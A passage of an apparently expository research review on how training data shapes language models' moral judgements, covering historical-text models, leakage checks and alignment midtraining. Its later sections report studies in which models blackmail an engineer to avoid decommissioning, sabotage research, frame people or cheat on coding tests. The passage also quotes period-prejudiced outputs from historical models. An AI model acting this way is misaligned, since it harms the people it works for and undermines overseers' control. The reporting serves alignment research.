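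ProgressGym uses its models as stand-ins for the people of each century and sets three tasks for alignment methods: keeping up with values as they change, predicting the next century's values from those of earlier centuries, and managing the loop in which people and a model influence each other. The prediction task comes closest to testing whether a model can move beyond the moral views in its training text, but it rewards extending a trend. A method could predict that approval of slavery will keep falling without containing any reason why slavery is wrong.

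Madhusudan and colleagues (2025) did something similar on a shorter timescale. They fine-tuned models on each decade's books from BookPAGE, a corpus of 593 works of fiction published between 1950 and 2019, and gave all the models the same prompts. The share of answers that put women in leadership roles rose from 8 per cent with books from the 1950s to 22 per cent with books from the 2010s. References to same-sex relationships rose from none with books from the 1980s to 10 per cent with books from the 2000s. The answers did not always become more tolerant. Negative portrayals of Islam rose from 26 to 38 per cent in the 2000s. The study measured portrayals rather than moral judgements, but because the versions started from the same model, the books are the most likely cause of the differences between them.

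Both projects are of limited use here because their models were trained on the modern web before the old books. Fine-tuning changes which attitudes a model expresses first but leaves much of what it learned earlier in place. The study of GPT-4o also tested a fine-tuned version of a smaller model from the same family. Readers mistook its answer for the real passage 30 per cent of the time, far more often than with prompting, but they still chose the real passage almost twice as often. Fine-tuning studies show that old books can bring out old attitudes, but finding out what a model lacks when it has never seen newer text requires training one from scratch on old text alone.

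### Models built from nothing but old text

Several groups have now done so, and the table lists four of their projects. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and models with more of them are usually more capable.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Intended end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English | 1930 |
| Ranke-4B (a family) | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | several, from 1913 to 1946 |
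| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English, from 1700 on | 1913 |
| Lüshi-1840 | 0.98 billion | 1.28 billion characters of classical Chinese | 1840 |

Levine and colleagues trained Talkie on books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They stopped at the end of 1930 because American copyright has expired on works up to that date. They also trained a "modern twin", with the same design and the same amount of computation, on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The twin does better on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halves the gap. The two are close on basic language understanding and arithmetic. The download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, offers the twin for controlled comparisons, and the twin is the best control available for measuring what the old text contributed.

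Economic historians built Ranke-4B (Göttlich and colleagues, 2025), a family of models whose training text ends at different dates. One could ask the same moral question of a model whose text ends before the First World War and one whose text ends after the Second, and see whether the answer changes with the date. This comparison would avoid most of the differences in genre and print quality between old books and web pages.

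*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, whose developers took most care over the later training. Examples written by a modern model would have introduced modern language and attitudes, so the developers required every word of an example answer to come from a passage printed before 1913, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". They used Claude to write some of the questions, but people checked these for later knowledge.

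*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) shows how hard it can be to cut a corpus off at a given date. Scanned library books have a publication year, but the open collections of old Chinese texts have at best a dynasty label. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines, which put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting corpus contained hardly anything from the two centuries before 1840 and thousands of mentions of emperors who reigned after 1840. Liu then had a modern language model sort the books by title, category and opening lines, deleted paragraphs with names that indicated a later date, and trained again on 12,262 books. Liu didn't test the model's moral judgement, but warns that the model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy.

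### Checking where the knowledge stops

An end date is a plan for the corpus, and later material still gets in. Researchers call this *leakage*. The usual check measures how surprising a model finds descriptions of dated events. If the corpus really stops in 1913, events from 1920 should be harder to predict than events from 1900. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines and calculated the surprise in bits per byte:

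bits per byte = L / (B × ln 2)

L is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token of the description. Dividing L by ln 2, about 0.693, converts it to bits. B is the length of the description in bytes, and in English a byte is roughly a letter. Dividing by B makes models comparable even if they split text into tokens differently. A score of 1 means the model gave each letter a probability of one half, on average, and a higher score means the description was less predictable for the model.

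Talkie's base model scored 1.14 on events before its end date and 1.61 on events after it, while TypewriterLM went from 1.24 to 1.60. Over a description 100 letters long, talkie's increase adds up to about 47 bits, which makes the later description around a hundred trillion times less probable. Descriptions of recent events might be harder to predict for some other reason, such as newer vocabulary, so Luo and colleagues ran a modern Llama model on the same events, and its scores stayed fairly flat.

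Liu built this control into the measure by dividing each score by a modern model's score on the same text. On a chronicle of the Qing dynasty, this ratio was 38 per cent higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. Liu then trained smaller models with and without the court records of the later reigns. Adding those records cut the rise from 33 to 16 per cent, and the two models' results began to differ in the 1820s, where the added records begin, so the measure responds to what is in the corpus. The measure also showed that Lüshi-1840's knowledge becomes sparser from around 1820, twenty years before its nominal date.

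The measure can't detect a small leak. Liu searched the cleaned corpus with a new set of clues and found at least four books that were probably written after the cutoff, as well as a medical classic that still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of Liu's tests of the model would have revealed these.

A more direct check is to ask about later events. Luo and colleagues asked each model to explain an event and give its year. Talkie's chat version did both for 34.5 per cent of events before its end date and for practically none after it. When they counted any correct detail that wasn't in the question, it succeeded for 53.3 per cent of the earlier events and 0.9 per cent of the later ones (about nine of 1,025).

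Later knowledge usually leaks into these models through documents with misleading dates. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a book from 1925 with a preface from its 1960 edition. An early version of TypewriterLM could explain the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to the journal of the US House of Representatives, which the library catalogue dates to 1789 because the series began that year. An early version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The released version can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

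Values that leak in from later text are harder to detect than facts. A model that can describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964 was clearly trained on text from 1964 or later. The opinion that segregation is unjust isn't similar proof of leakage, because some people already held it in 1880. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values may have entered their model without showing up in any of their tests.

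### Talkie and GPT-5.5 on twelve practices

In the most detailed moral test so far of a model trained on historical text, Yakura and colleagues found that talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of twelve practices. They began with about 420 questions, mostly from old Gallup polls, plus 44 from the General Social Survey, which has polled Americans since 1972. They kept the 41 questions that asked for a moral evaluation, that a reader in 1930 would have understood, and that didn't depend on later events. From these they selected eight Gallup questions and four from the General Social Survey. The topics were married women's paid work, contraception, capital punishment, physical punishment of children, euthanasia, abortion, interracial marriage, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, women in high political office, police permits for guns, and employing an openly gay teacher.

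A historical-text model may not handle a survey question well, but it can finish a sentence, so the researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence. In 1936, Gallup had asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. The researchers rewrote this as a statement that such a woman taking a paying job "is ___ because ___". The sentence contained no moral words, so any evaluation had to come from the model. Small changes in wording mattered a good deal. Talkie treated "For a woman to end a pregnancy is" as being about childbirth, so the researchers had to add "deliberately".

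The model filled the two blanks separately, first with a one-word judgement and then with a reason of at most twelve words. It answered each item 25 times with the usual random sampling, and the side that most answers took counted as its position. One representative answer from talkie was that interracial marriage is "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". Another called the death penalty for murder "justifiable".

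The researchers tested GPT-5.5 differently. In 94 of its first 300 answers, it commented on the question without taking a position on the practice. The researchers then allowed it only two options, for or against. Its tendency to avoid taking sides probably comes from post-training, so the positions it took when forced to choose don't cleanly reflect its training corpus either.

The choice of topics also helped to produce the disagreement. Yakura and colleagues wanted contested questions, so they ranked the General Social Survey's questions by how far public opinion had moved. They note that ten out of twelve therefore doesn't show how often the two models disagree about morality in general. The models might always agree about theft or perjury, for example.

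To check whether talkie's verdicts were typical of its period, the researchers compared them with the oldest available poll on each Gallup item. The direction matched on five of eight items, or five of seven without abortion, where the 1962 poll asked about a particular case. This is weak evidence that the verdicts were typical, because random guessing would match at least five of eight more than a third of the time. The polls also date from 1936 to 1969, all later than talkie's corpus, so where the two disagree, talkie may have misrepresented its period or opinion may have changed before Gallup asked.

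The paper is also unclear about which version of talkie gave the answers. One appendix calls it instruction-tuned, but the next says that the historical model has no instruction tuning and can't follow instructions. The base model's verdicts would come only from the corpus and the prompt, while those of the instruction-tuned version would also reflect a modern model's influence.

The twelve items were made for an experiment on 240 people. Those who spent a session predicting and questioning talkie's answers came away with a lower estimate of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty.

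### Other explanations for the disagreement

Talkie and GPT-5.5 differ in much more than the date of their text, and the differences don't all point the same way.

Leakage would make talkie's answers more modern, so it can't explain why they were old-fashioned. If anything, it hides part of the gap. But it would seriously weaken any claim that talkie had reached a modern verdict unaided, because the verdict might have come from a stray modern preface in the training data. Talkie's post-training raises the same concern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored its answers, and the last round of training used conversations between talkie and the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Sonnet scored the answers on following instructions, not on moral content, but it may well have given higher scores to answers that were reasonable by its own standards.

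Poor scans and small size have the different effect of making talkie less capable. Its entire corpus was scanned from paper, and older scanning software misreads all but the cleanest pages. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such scans learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on the same texts typed out by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. They avoided more accurate modern software because it tends to insert modern facts. A weak model may miss a distinction that is clear in its corpus, and instead give whatever judgement most often follows the words in the prompt. So if talkie fails to follow a moral argument, this may be because it can't follow arguments of that length on any subject.

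The modern twin is the same size as talkie, and Yakura and colleagues name it as the closer comparison for future work. The two models' training texts still differ in more than age, since web pages contain no scanning errors and cover different subjects from patents and court reports. Nobody seems to have tested the twin on the twelve items. Underwood and colleagues tested both models on *Chronologic*, though not on moral verdicts as such. Some of its questions are about what a particular kind of writer would have said, and a model passes if it gives the real answer a higher probability than each of three to seven false ones. Talkie's base model passed 24.9 per cent of these and the twin 13.6 per cent, so the old text clearly made a difference. But guessing would get between an eighth and a quarter of them right, so talkie isn't good at this, and the twin's score is low partly because a modern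 model gives high probability to false answers from modern sources.

One of these questions also shows why it is misleading to speak of "the" view of a period. It concerns how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to the start of Western education in India. A British government commission credited Macaulay, but forty years later, in 1922, the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu wrote that Indians had taken the lead themselves. Both views were in print in English, so a model's most frequent answer will depend partly on which kind of book the libraries kept. Nearly 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's corpus comes from Harvard's library collections.

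Some arguments reached print long after they were written. Around 1785 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay against punishing sex between men. He didn't dare publish it, and it first appeared in print in 1978. On same-sex relations, talkie's answers reflect what people were willing to print, which was a narrower range of views than people held.

### Holding an old view and being unable to reach a newer one

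If all these problems were solved and talkie still disapproved of interracial marriage, that would show that its default verdict is inherited, but not that it lacks the concepts for a different verdict or couldn't reach one.

Even a model's default output depends on the prompt. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes small models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", two of them continued it as a newspaper column, and one produced the antisemitic stereotype of the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. Given the neutral opening of a news item from Warsaw, the larger model wrote a birth notice. The phrase "the Jewish question" was part of a hostile way of writing about Jews, and a text predictor continues in the style of its prompt. These single samples show only that the prejudice can be elicited, not whether it would also appear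 in an answer about, say, a Jewish neighbour's lawsuit.

Talkie's answers to the twelve items weren't uniform either. On euthanasia and the physical punishment of children, its 25 draws fell on both sides, as one would expect from a corpus that contains disagreement. By 1930 American women had been voting for ten years and two states had elected women governors. Margaret Sanger had campaigned for contraception since the 1910s, and Bertrand Russell had defended it, along with sex before marriage, in *Marriage and Morals* (1929). A corpus of 260 billion tokens very probably contains these debates at length. If talkie nonetheless answers that contraception is wrong, the answer reflects the more common view in its corpus, or the view that the prompt happens to elicit, rather than a lack of training data on the other side.

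The twelve items therefore differ in what they could show. A modern verdict from talkie on contraception would only mean that it had adopted a minority view from its corpus. The corpus probably contains very little defence of the modern view on the openly gay teacher, so talkie would need some reasoning of its own to reach that view. Results for the two kinds of item should be reported separately, because an average over all twelve hides the difference.

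There are hints that talkie has materials for such reasoning. In the free conversations of the 240-person experiment, participants often pointed out that its general statements in favor of equality didn't fit its judgments of particular groups. Campbell and Kumar think this kind of inconsistency moves people to change their minds. Yakura and colleagues studied what the participants asked, but did not measure whether talkie's verdicts changed when someone confronted it.

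### Giving an old model new arguments

No published study seems to have given a historical-text model arguments or testimony and measured whether its moral verdict changes. A test of talkie's ability to program provides a precedent. Levine and colleagues gave a series of old-text models, and modern counterparts of the same design, a standard set of small tasks in Python, a programming language that appeared sixty years after talkie's corpus ends. For each task, they showed the model a few randomly chosen example programs and counted the task as solved if any of a hundred attempts worked. The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones, but they improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet,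 and talkie changed a plus sign to a minus sign to produce the function that decodes it.

The moral version would start with a verdict that the model gives reliably, such as talkie's on interracial marriage. Its stated reason was that differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage. This is partly a claim of fact, and evidence can bear on it. Researchers could put different material in front of the unfinished sentence and see how the proportion of favourable verdicts changes:

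- an argument, for example that people accept marriages across differences of nation and class, and that if cruel neighbours make a couple unhappy, the neighbours are to blame;
- testimony, such as letters in which couples describe an ordinary married life;
- a bad argument for the same conclusion, for example that such marriages must be right because many of them take place in June;
- a passage of the same length about something else.

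The test needs the bad argument because text that favours a conclusion tends to go on favouring it, so a text predictor may shift towards approval whatever the quality of the reasons. Only a larger shift for good reasons than for bad ones would suggest that the reasons themselves had an effect. A further check is whether the shift extends to related cases but not to unrelated ones. A model that has taken in the argument about neighbours should also become more favourable to teaching children of different races in the same school, where people raised similar objections, but not to forced marriage. This would be the moral counterpart of changing the plus sign to a minus sign, since both are small steps from an example to a case that the example doesn't mention.

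Counting a single success in a hundred attempts works for Python programs, which either run correctly or don't, but not for moral verdicts, because talkie could output "admirable" once in a hundred draws by chance. The moral test needs a shift in verdict that holds across many draws and several wordings, with reasons that fit the verdict.

The modern twin would be a useful control for a practice that appears in neither corpus, but not for interracial marriage, because it has presumably already absorbed the modern view. Researchers could invent a custom, describe whom it helps and harms, and give both models the same arguments about it. If neither model can follow them, models of this size are too weak for the test. If only the twin can, the cause is somewhere in the old text, perhaps only in its scanning errors. If both can, but arguments don't change talkie's answer on interracial marriage,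 the obstacle is what its corpus contains about race. That last result would be the best evidence that the old text limits more than the model's default answer.

The arguments should be worded in the style of the period. When Luo and colleagues rewrote part of a standard test of everyday reasoning in old-fashioned prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36 to 40 per cent, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66 to 54 per cent. An argument written like a modern newspaper article could fail to change an old model's answer merely because the wording is unfamiliar. Researchers could avoid this by taking arguments from texts held out of the training corpus, such as a little-known pamphlet from 1910. This would also show whether reasons available in the model's own period can change its answers.

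If talkie did change its moral judgment, researchers would have to search its corpus for writing on the same subject from after its cutoff date, because a few pages of a congressional journal from the 1960s might contain the argument in the prompt and the verdict it led to.

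## Changing the training data and tracing answers back to it

Talkie and its modern twin differ in nearly all of their training text, so comparing them can't show which documents affected a particular verdict. Researchers have two ways to narrow down which documents matter. In an *intervention*, they add or remove training documents, train the model again and measure how its moral behaviour changes. In *attribution*, they start from one of the model's answers and look for the training documents that led to it. An intervention can establish a cause, but it requires a training run and only tests documents the researchers already thought of. Attribution can find documents nobody suspected, but it only estimates their influence or shows that they resemble the answer, so an intervention is still needed to confirm that they affected it.

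### Searching for the documents behind an answer

The simplest kind of attribution looks for matching text. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, takes an answer from one of the institute's Olmo models, finds long stretches of it that occur word for word in the training data, and shows the user the documents that contain them. The search is fast because the institute has indexed Olmo's published training data.

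Searching the training data for matching text works well when a model recites a passage, but much less well for moral judgements, which people can word in many ways. Suppose someone asks an Olmo model about a typist whose employer keeps touching her, and it answers that nobody should have to put up with this to keep a job. A search for "to keep a job" would return thousands of irrelevant pages and miss pages that condemn such employers in other words. Even an exact match doesn't show that the model would have answered differently without that page.

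*Influence functions* address this last point. They estimate how the probability of an answer would change if one document had been missing from the training data, without anyone having to retrain the model. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted the method from statistics to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The idea is that training moves the model's parameters to a point where the pulls of all the documents balance. Taking one document away shifts the balance slightly, and the shift changes the answer's probability:

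change in log p(answer) ≈ −(1/n) × g_answerᵀ H⁻¹ g_document

Here n is the number of training documents. The gradient g_document gives, for each parameter, how fast the document's log-probability rises as that parameter increases, and g_answer gives the same for the answer. H describes how sharply the model's predictions on the whole training set get worse as the parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the parameters can change with little effect on those predictions. If the same parameter changes make both the document and the answer more likely, removing the document makes the answer less likely.

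For a model with two parameters and 1,000 training documents, g_answer might be (2, 1) and g_document (3, −1), with H having 2 and 1 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The first parameter contributes 2 × 3 / 2 = 3. The second contributes 1 × (−1) / 1 = −1, which is negative because its entries in g_answer and g_document have opposite signs. The total is 2, so removing the document changes the answer's log-probability by −2 / 1,000 = −0.002, which lowers its probability by about 0.2 per cent.

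In a real model H would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) did so for models with up to 52 billion parameters. For small models, the most influential documents often just shared phrases with the answer. For the largest models, they more often dealt with a related theme in different words, so text matching would have missed them.

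The method is weakest for views that many documents share. If a million pages condemn cruelty to children, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so every page gets a score near zero, even if together they produced the model's verdict. Adding up the scores won't reliably predict the effect of removing all the pages, because the formula assumes that the model's parameters barely change.

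Attribution scores also don't explain why some documents prevailed over others. Some document will always score highest for a given answer, whatever the data as a whole teaches. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* describes a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 that began to validate a user's psychotic beliefs after preference optimisation. The researchers scored every pair of training answers with a related method that compares the model's internal activity on the preferred answer and the rejected one. The top-scoring pair rewarded complying over refusing, which fits the new behaviour, but the bottom-scoring pair rewarded refusing, and the scores didn't explain why the model had learned to comply anyway.

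The researchers therefore tried to predict from a whole dataset how training on it would change a model's ranking of 265 values, such as privacy or luxury. Their predictions were generally better than chance. Using an apparently random 1 per cent of the data gave similar results, so the predictive information was probably spread throughout the dataset. One dataset contained only faulty computer code, yet training on it weakened some of the model's safety-related values. A comparison based on the model's internal activity predicted this moderately well, but one based on the meaning of the text couldn't. Training text can therefore change moral behaviour without mentioning anything moral, and a search for moral content would miss such text.

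### Adding and removing documents

When researchers change the training data themselves, they know exactly what they changed. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Jasmine Brazilek and Miles Tidmarsh trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,700 synthetic documents (the paper's figures vary from 2,500 to 3,000). Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the documents in formats such as institutional reports and policy papers. The documents linked AI assistants with empathy for animals and presented animal welfare as something that competent institutions consider and that leads to better results, without telling the reader to care about animals. The researchers trained a second copy of the model on a similar number of short conversations in which a user asks about an animal and an assistant answers compassionately.

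Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested both models on ANIMA, 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife, research and encounters with invented species. A judge model passes or fails each answer on whichever of 13 criteria apply, such as considering the animals' interests and avoiding unwarranted certainty. The model trained on documents scored 76.8 per cent and the one trained on conversations 40.4 per cent.

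The first model learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the second from 0.19 million, so the result doesn't show that documents are a better format for teaching values. The judge was also Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which may have favoured a model that had learned to write like it. That could help explain why documents by Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7 per cent, while documents that Grok-4-Fast and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from the same templates led to 37.3 and 38.4 per cent. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Flash-Lite wrote better training data.

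Their tests of transfer matter more for whether training data sets a limit. The added documents about animals never mentioned humans, but the model trained on them showed significantly more compassion towards people on a 15-question test than a control trained on documents about urban density. The difference remained significant after further fine-tuning on unrelated data. On ANIMA the model scored 55.7 per cent and the control 44.8 per cent, so much of an ANIMA score has nothing to do with documents about animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also report transfer to invented beings that the documents had never described. In the comparison with conversations, both models got full marks on control questions about things that resemble sentient beings but plainly can't feel, so neither simply extended concern to everything.

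A model that had learned only a list of verdicts about particular animals would have had no basis for judging an invented one. In this experiment, the training text strengthened a concept that the model applied beyond the examples in that text. However, the template for the documents used general terms such as "non-human entities", which already cover an invented creature. A stricter test would train the model on documents about only dogs and pigs, with no general terms, and then ask it about an octopus and an imaginary animal.

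Compassion for humans was absent from the added documents but present throughout Llama's pretraining data, so the new documents probably made an existing concept easier for the model to use. The experiment is therefore evidence about unused concepts and inherited verdicts, but it can't show that a model could acquire a concept missing from its whole corpus.

The transfer may also be less specific than it looks. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on preference data for fifteen values, including empathy, honesty and privacy. Training on one value also brought out related values and sometimes contrasting ones. Training on any of the values, even violence, made the models' language more human-like, validating and sycophantic. A model that seems to have extended its compassion from animals to people may therefore partly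 have become warmer in tone, and a judge model could easily score the warmer tone as compassion.

Removing documents is the more direct test of whether a model needs them, but the result is hard to interpret if the behaviour remains. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that deleting fine-tuning examples with an unwanted property often fails to remove that property from the model. They studied a version of Gemini that was confused about the date and would resort to blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with a different model's removed these behaviours, but deleting the prompts and their answers did not. The remaining examples seem to have passed on the habits of the model that wrote them, though Engels and Nanda don't know which features of the data carried these habits.

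If a model still condemned cruelty after its developers had deleted every document about cruelty from its training data, that wouldn't prove it had worked out the verdict for itself. It might have learned the verdict from text on other subjects, written by people or models that held the same view. Training a model only on historical text comes closest to removing a whole moral outlook, because the developers exclude later text on every subject.

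### What later training does to added values

An added value can be lost in later training, as happened in the comparison of documents with conversations. After 2,500 ordinary instruction examples unrelated to animals, the ANIMA score of the model trained on documents fell from 76.8 to 47.9 per cent, while that of the model trained on conversations rose from 40.4 to 41.7. After 5,000 examples, they scored 52.2 and 51.7 per cent, and the difference was no longer significant. Brazilek and Tidmarsh list survival through later fine-tuning among their findings, but that fits the test of compassion towards humans better than this one. The second model's score rose even though the examples were unrelated to animals, so ANIMA partly measures how well a model answers questions of any kind.

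The subject of the later training also matters. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started from a Llama model midtrained on compassion documents, which scored 60.2 per cent on the 30 English questions of a newer version of ANIMA. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness and another on 5,000 coding examples. The helpfulness copy fell to 35.7 per cent, while the coding copy scored 65.2 per cent, not significantly different from the starting score. On questions in other languages, the helpfulness copy scored 22.9 per cent and the coding copy 48.6 per cent, although all the later training was in English.

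One question comes from an Australian landowner considering whether to cull several hundred wild horses. The helpful copy recommended culling and fencing, gave the cost per animal, and scored zero. The coding copy also called culling possibly the most effective option, but it mentioned the difficulty of killing the horses humanely, described fertility control and relocation, and got full marks. In the first section's terms, post-training had left the helpful copy with an unused concept or a narrow option set.

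Seawell and colleagues think that helpfulness training interferes with compassion because both concern how to respond to people's problems, while coding is less related. Their experiment can't confirm this because it didn't include a third subject, such as mathematics, to show whether helpfulness data is unusually harmful or coding data unusually harmless. The copy trained for helpfulness also fell from 56 to 22 per cent on the control questions, so it may have lost general ability.

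On a broader test of moral reasoning, the coding copy led by 25.5 points on 67 English questions. When the researchers ran the test in three languages, its lead on the same English questions was only 2.8 points, so the larger figure needs confirmation.

Reinforcement learning lowered the score more, to 15.4 per cent after helpfulness training and 30.3 per cent after coding, with only 1,500 prompts. Coding data therefore halved compassion under reinforcement learning, although it had preserved it under another training method. The two reinforcement learning runs also used different reward models, which score answers during training, and this may explain some of the gap between them.

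Successive training stages can change a model's values in opposite directions. In the Olmo study, supervised fine-tuning raised safety-related values in the model's ranking, and preference optimisation lowered them again. Preference optimisation had a larger effect than Bhatia and colleagues' experiments on political stances would suggest, presumably because the two answers in many of Olmo's preference pairs differed in whether they complied with a risky request. The researchers also found that, for many commercial models, a ranking of values largely reflects how readily the model refuses requests.

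### Documents about how AI systems behave

Alignment means getting an AI system to act on the values its developers intend. *Alignment midtraining* tries to achieve this by training a model on documents in which AI systems behave well. Pretraining corpora contain a lot of science fiction and commentary about AIs that turn on people, and some researchers suspect that models learn from it how an AI is supposed to act. Tice and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models on synthetic documents about AIs that behave well or badly. Models trained on the good examples behaved better, and those trained on the bad examples behaved worse. According to Seawell and colleagues, the good examples cut misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent, though later training weakened the effect.

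OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* extended the test to a more realistic training process. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model. One was trained on 230,000 of the documents by Tice and colleagues in which an AI chooses the aligned action, another was trained on 230,000 in which it chooses the misaligned one, and the third skipped this stage. Each set contained about 340 million tokens, more than sixty times as many as the compassion documents. All three then received the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

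The researchers tested the versions at increasing distances from the documents:

- On multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the documents, the version with good examples did best and the one with bad examples worst. The differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found.
- In chat tests, which covered deception, harmful advice and difficult trade-offs, the two midtrained versions mostly scored about the same. Both did at least as well as the version with no such documents.
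- In tests where the model acted as an agent, for example on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

The documents' moral content therefore made a difference only in situations similar to those the documents described. On a chat benchmark about concern for people's long-term well-being, the version trained on bad examples even did better than the one trained on good examples. OpenAI's researchers have no firm explanation, but they suggest that documents of either kind may make alignment more prominent to the model, so that it learns good behaviour more readily in later training. If so, a story about a treacherous AI can teach a model what treachery is without making it treacherous.

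### Teaching reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) obtained much wider transfer. They used three scenarios in which Claude, acting as an agent, can reach its goal by doing something seriously wrong. In one, it reads in a company's emails that an engineer is about to decommission it and is also having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In the other two, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Averaged over the three scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 did the wrong thing in 22 per cent of runs.

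The researchers first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 scenarios nearly the same as the test, in which the assistant resists the temptation, but the rate only fell to 15 per cent. They then generated new responses with an instruction to think about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. In these responses, the assistant usually explained what would be wrong with the tempting action instead of just ignoring it. The rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with more data.

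A different dataset worked equally well with only 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million tokens of near copies of the test. In it, a *user* faces the dilemma, for example because breaking a rule would serve a reasonable goal, and Claude gives advice. The conversations contained no blackmail scenarios and no tools for the model to use. The quality of the advice was crucial, since the rate was 19 per cent when the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why).

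In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution combined with stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvements from documents and fine-tuning lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

Here a model learned to advise other people and then acted better in its own case, so the training affected its behavior well beyond the situations it described. The training still supplied much of what the model needed, because the advice spelled out principles that apply to both. Claude's corpus already contained many objections to blackmail, and Claude had to apply them when doing so conflicted with its assigned goal.

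Seven months later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on behalf of another Anthropic team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two statements are compatible if generalisation depends on the kind of training. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on near copies of the test improved the test score but not the model's results in separate audits of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never committed blackmail in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. The advice dataset was the best of many they tried, and they chose it because it transferred. An unselected dataset would probably do worse, as one would expect from Lindsey's "often". The same caution about selection applies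 to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents searched for ways to correct ten kinds of failure and the strongest methods carried over to new tests and larger models.

Documents a model was trained on earlier may also affect what it learns from fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the values they were supposed to have, then fine-tuned them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. The same examples of good behaviour fit several principles, and the documents seem to influence which of these a model learns. This might explain part of OpenAI's negative result, since its models had no later safety training for the documents to influence.

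Researchers could settle this by choosing several datasets in advance, some with reasons and some with only correct behaviour, and testing the models trained on each with cases increasingly unlike the training examples. They would need to write the most distant tests after training and report the results for every dataset, including the failures. If the effect of training on reasons faded much more slowly than the effect of training on behaviour alone, both Anthropic teams would be right. If it faded just as fast, the success with advice would look like a lucky match between one dataset and three scenarios.

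### Hidden or lost

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when Kutasov and colleagues gave the AI in a research-sabotage scenario a name other than Claude. They think its safety training had tied good behaviour to the character of Claude, and that in unfamiliar situations the model falls back on what pretraining taught it about AIs. The result suggests that post-training can leave much of what a model learned earlier in place. Here, what remained seems to be worse than the trained behaviour, but post-training could hide a useful moral concept in the same way.

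Seawell and colleagues raise this possibility for compassion. They cite Kotha and colleagues (2024), who argue that fine-tuning mostly changes which task a model infers from a prompt and erases little of what it learned before. On this account, the copy that recommended culling the horses had learned to treat the landowner's message as a request for logistics, but it could still have discussed the horses' suffering if the message had called for it.

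Researchers could check by asking that copy directly whether the horses' suffering matters, or by asking it to answer as a vet. If its answer was as good as the one the model gave before helpfulness training, the concept was only hidden. If not, they could retrain it on a few dozen of the compassion documents, alongside a copy that had the same helpfulness training but had never seen any of those documents. If the first copy learned faster, something had survived from its earlier training on the documents. If both learned at the same rate, the helpfulness training had probably erased what the documents added.

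## Moral survey answers across cultures and languages

Researchers can also look for the influence of a corpus without changing the training data. People in rich, well-connected countries wrote much of the text on the web, and English is its most common language. If a model's moral judgments mostly reflect the views in its training text, its answers should resemble those of people in these countries more than those of people elsewhere. Researchers can test this by comparing the model's answers with international surveys, in which thousands of people in dozens of countries have answered the same questions.

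### Measuring how close a model is to a country

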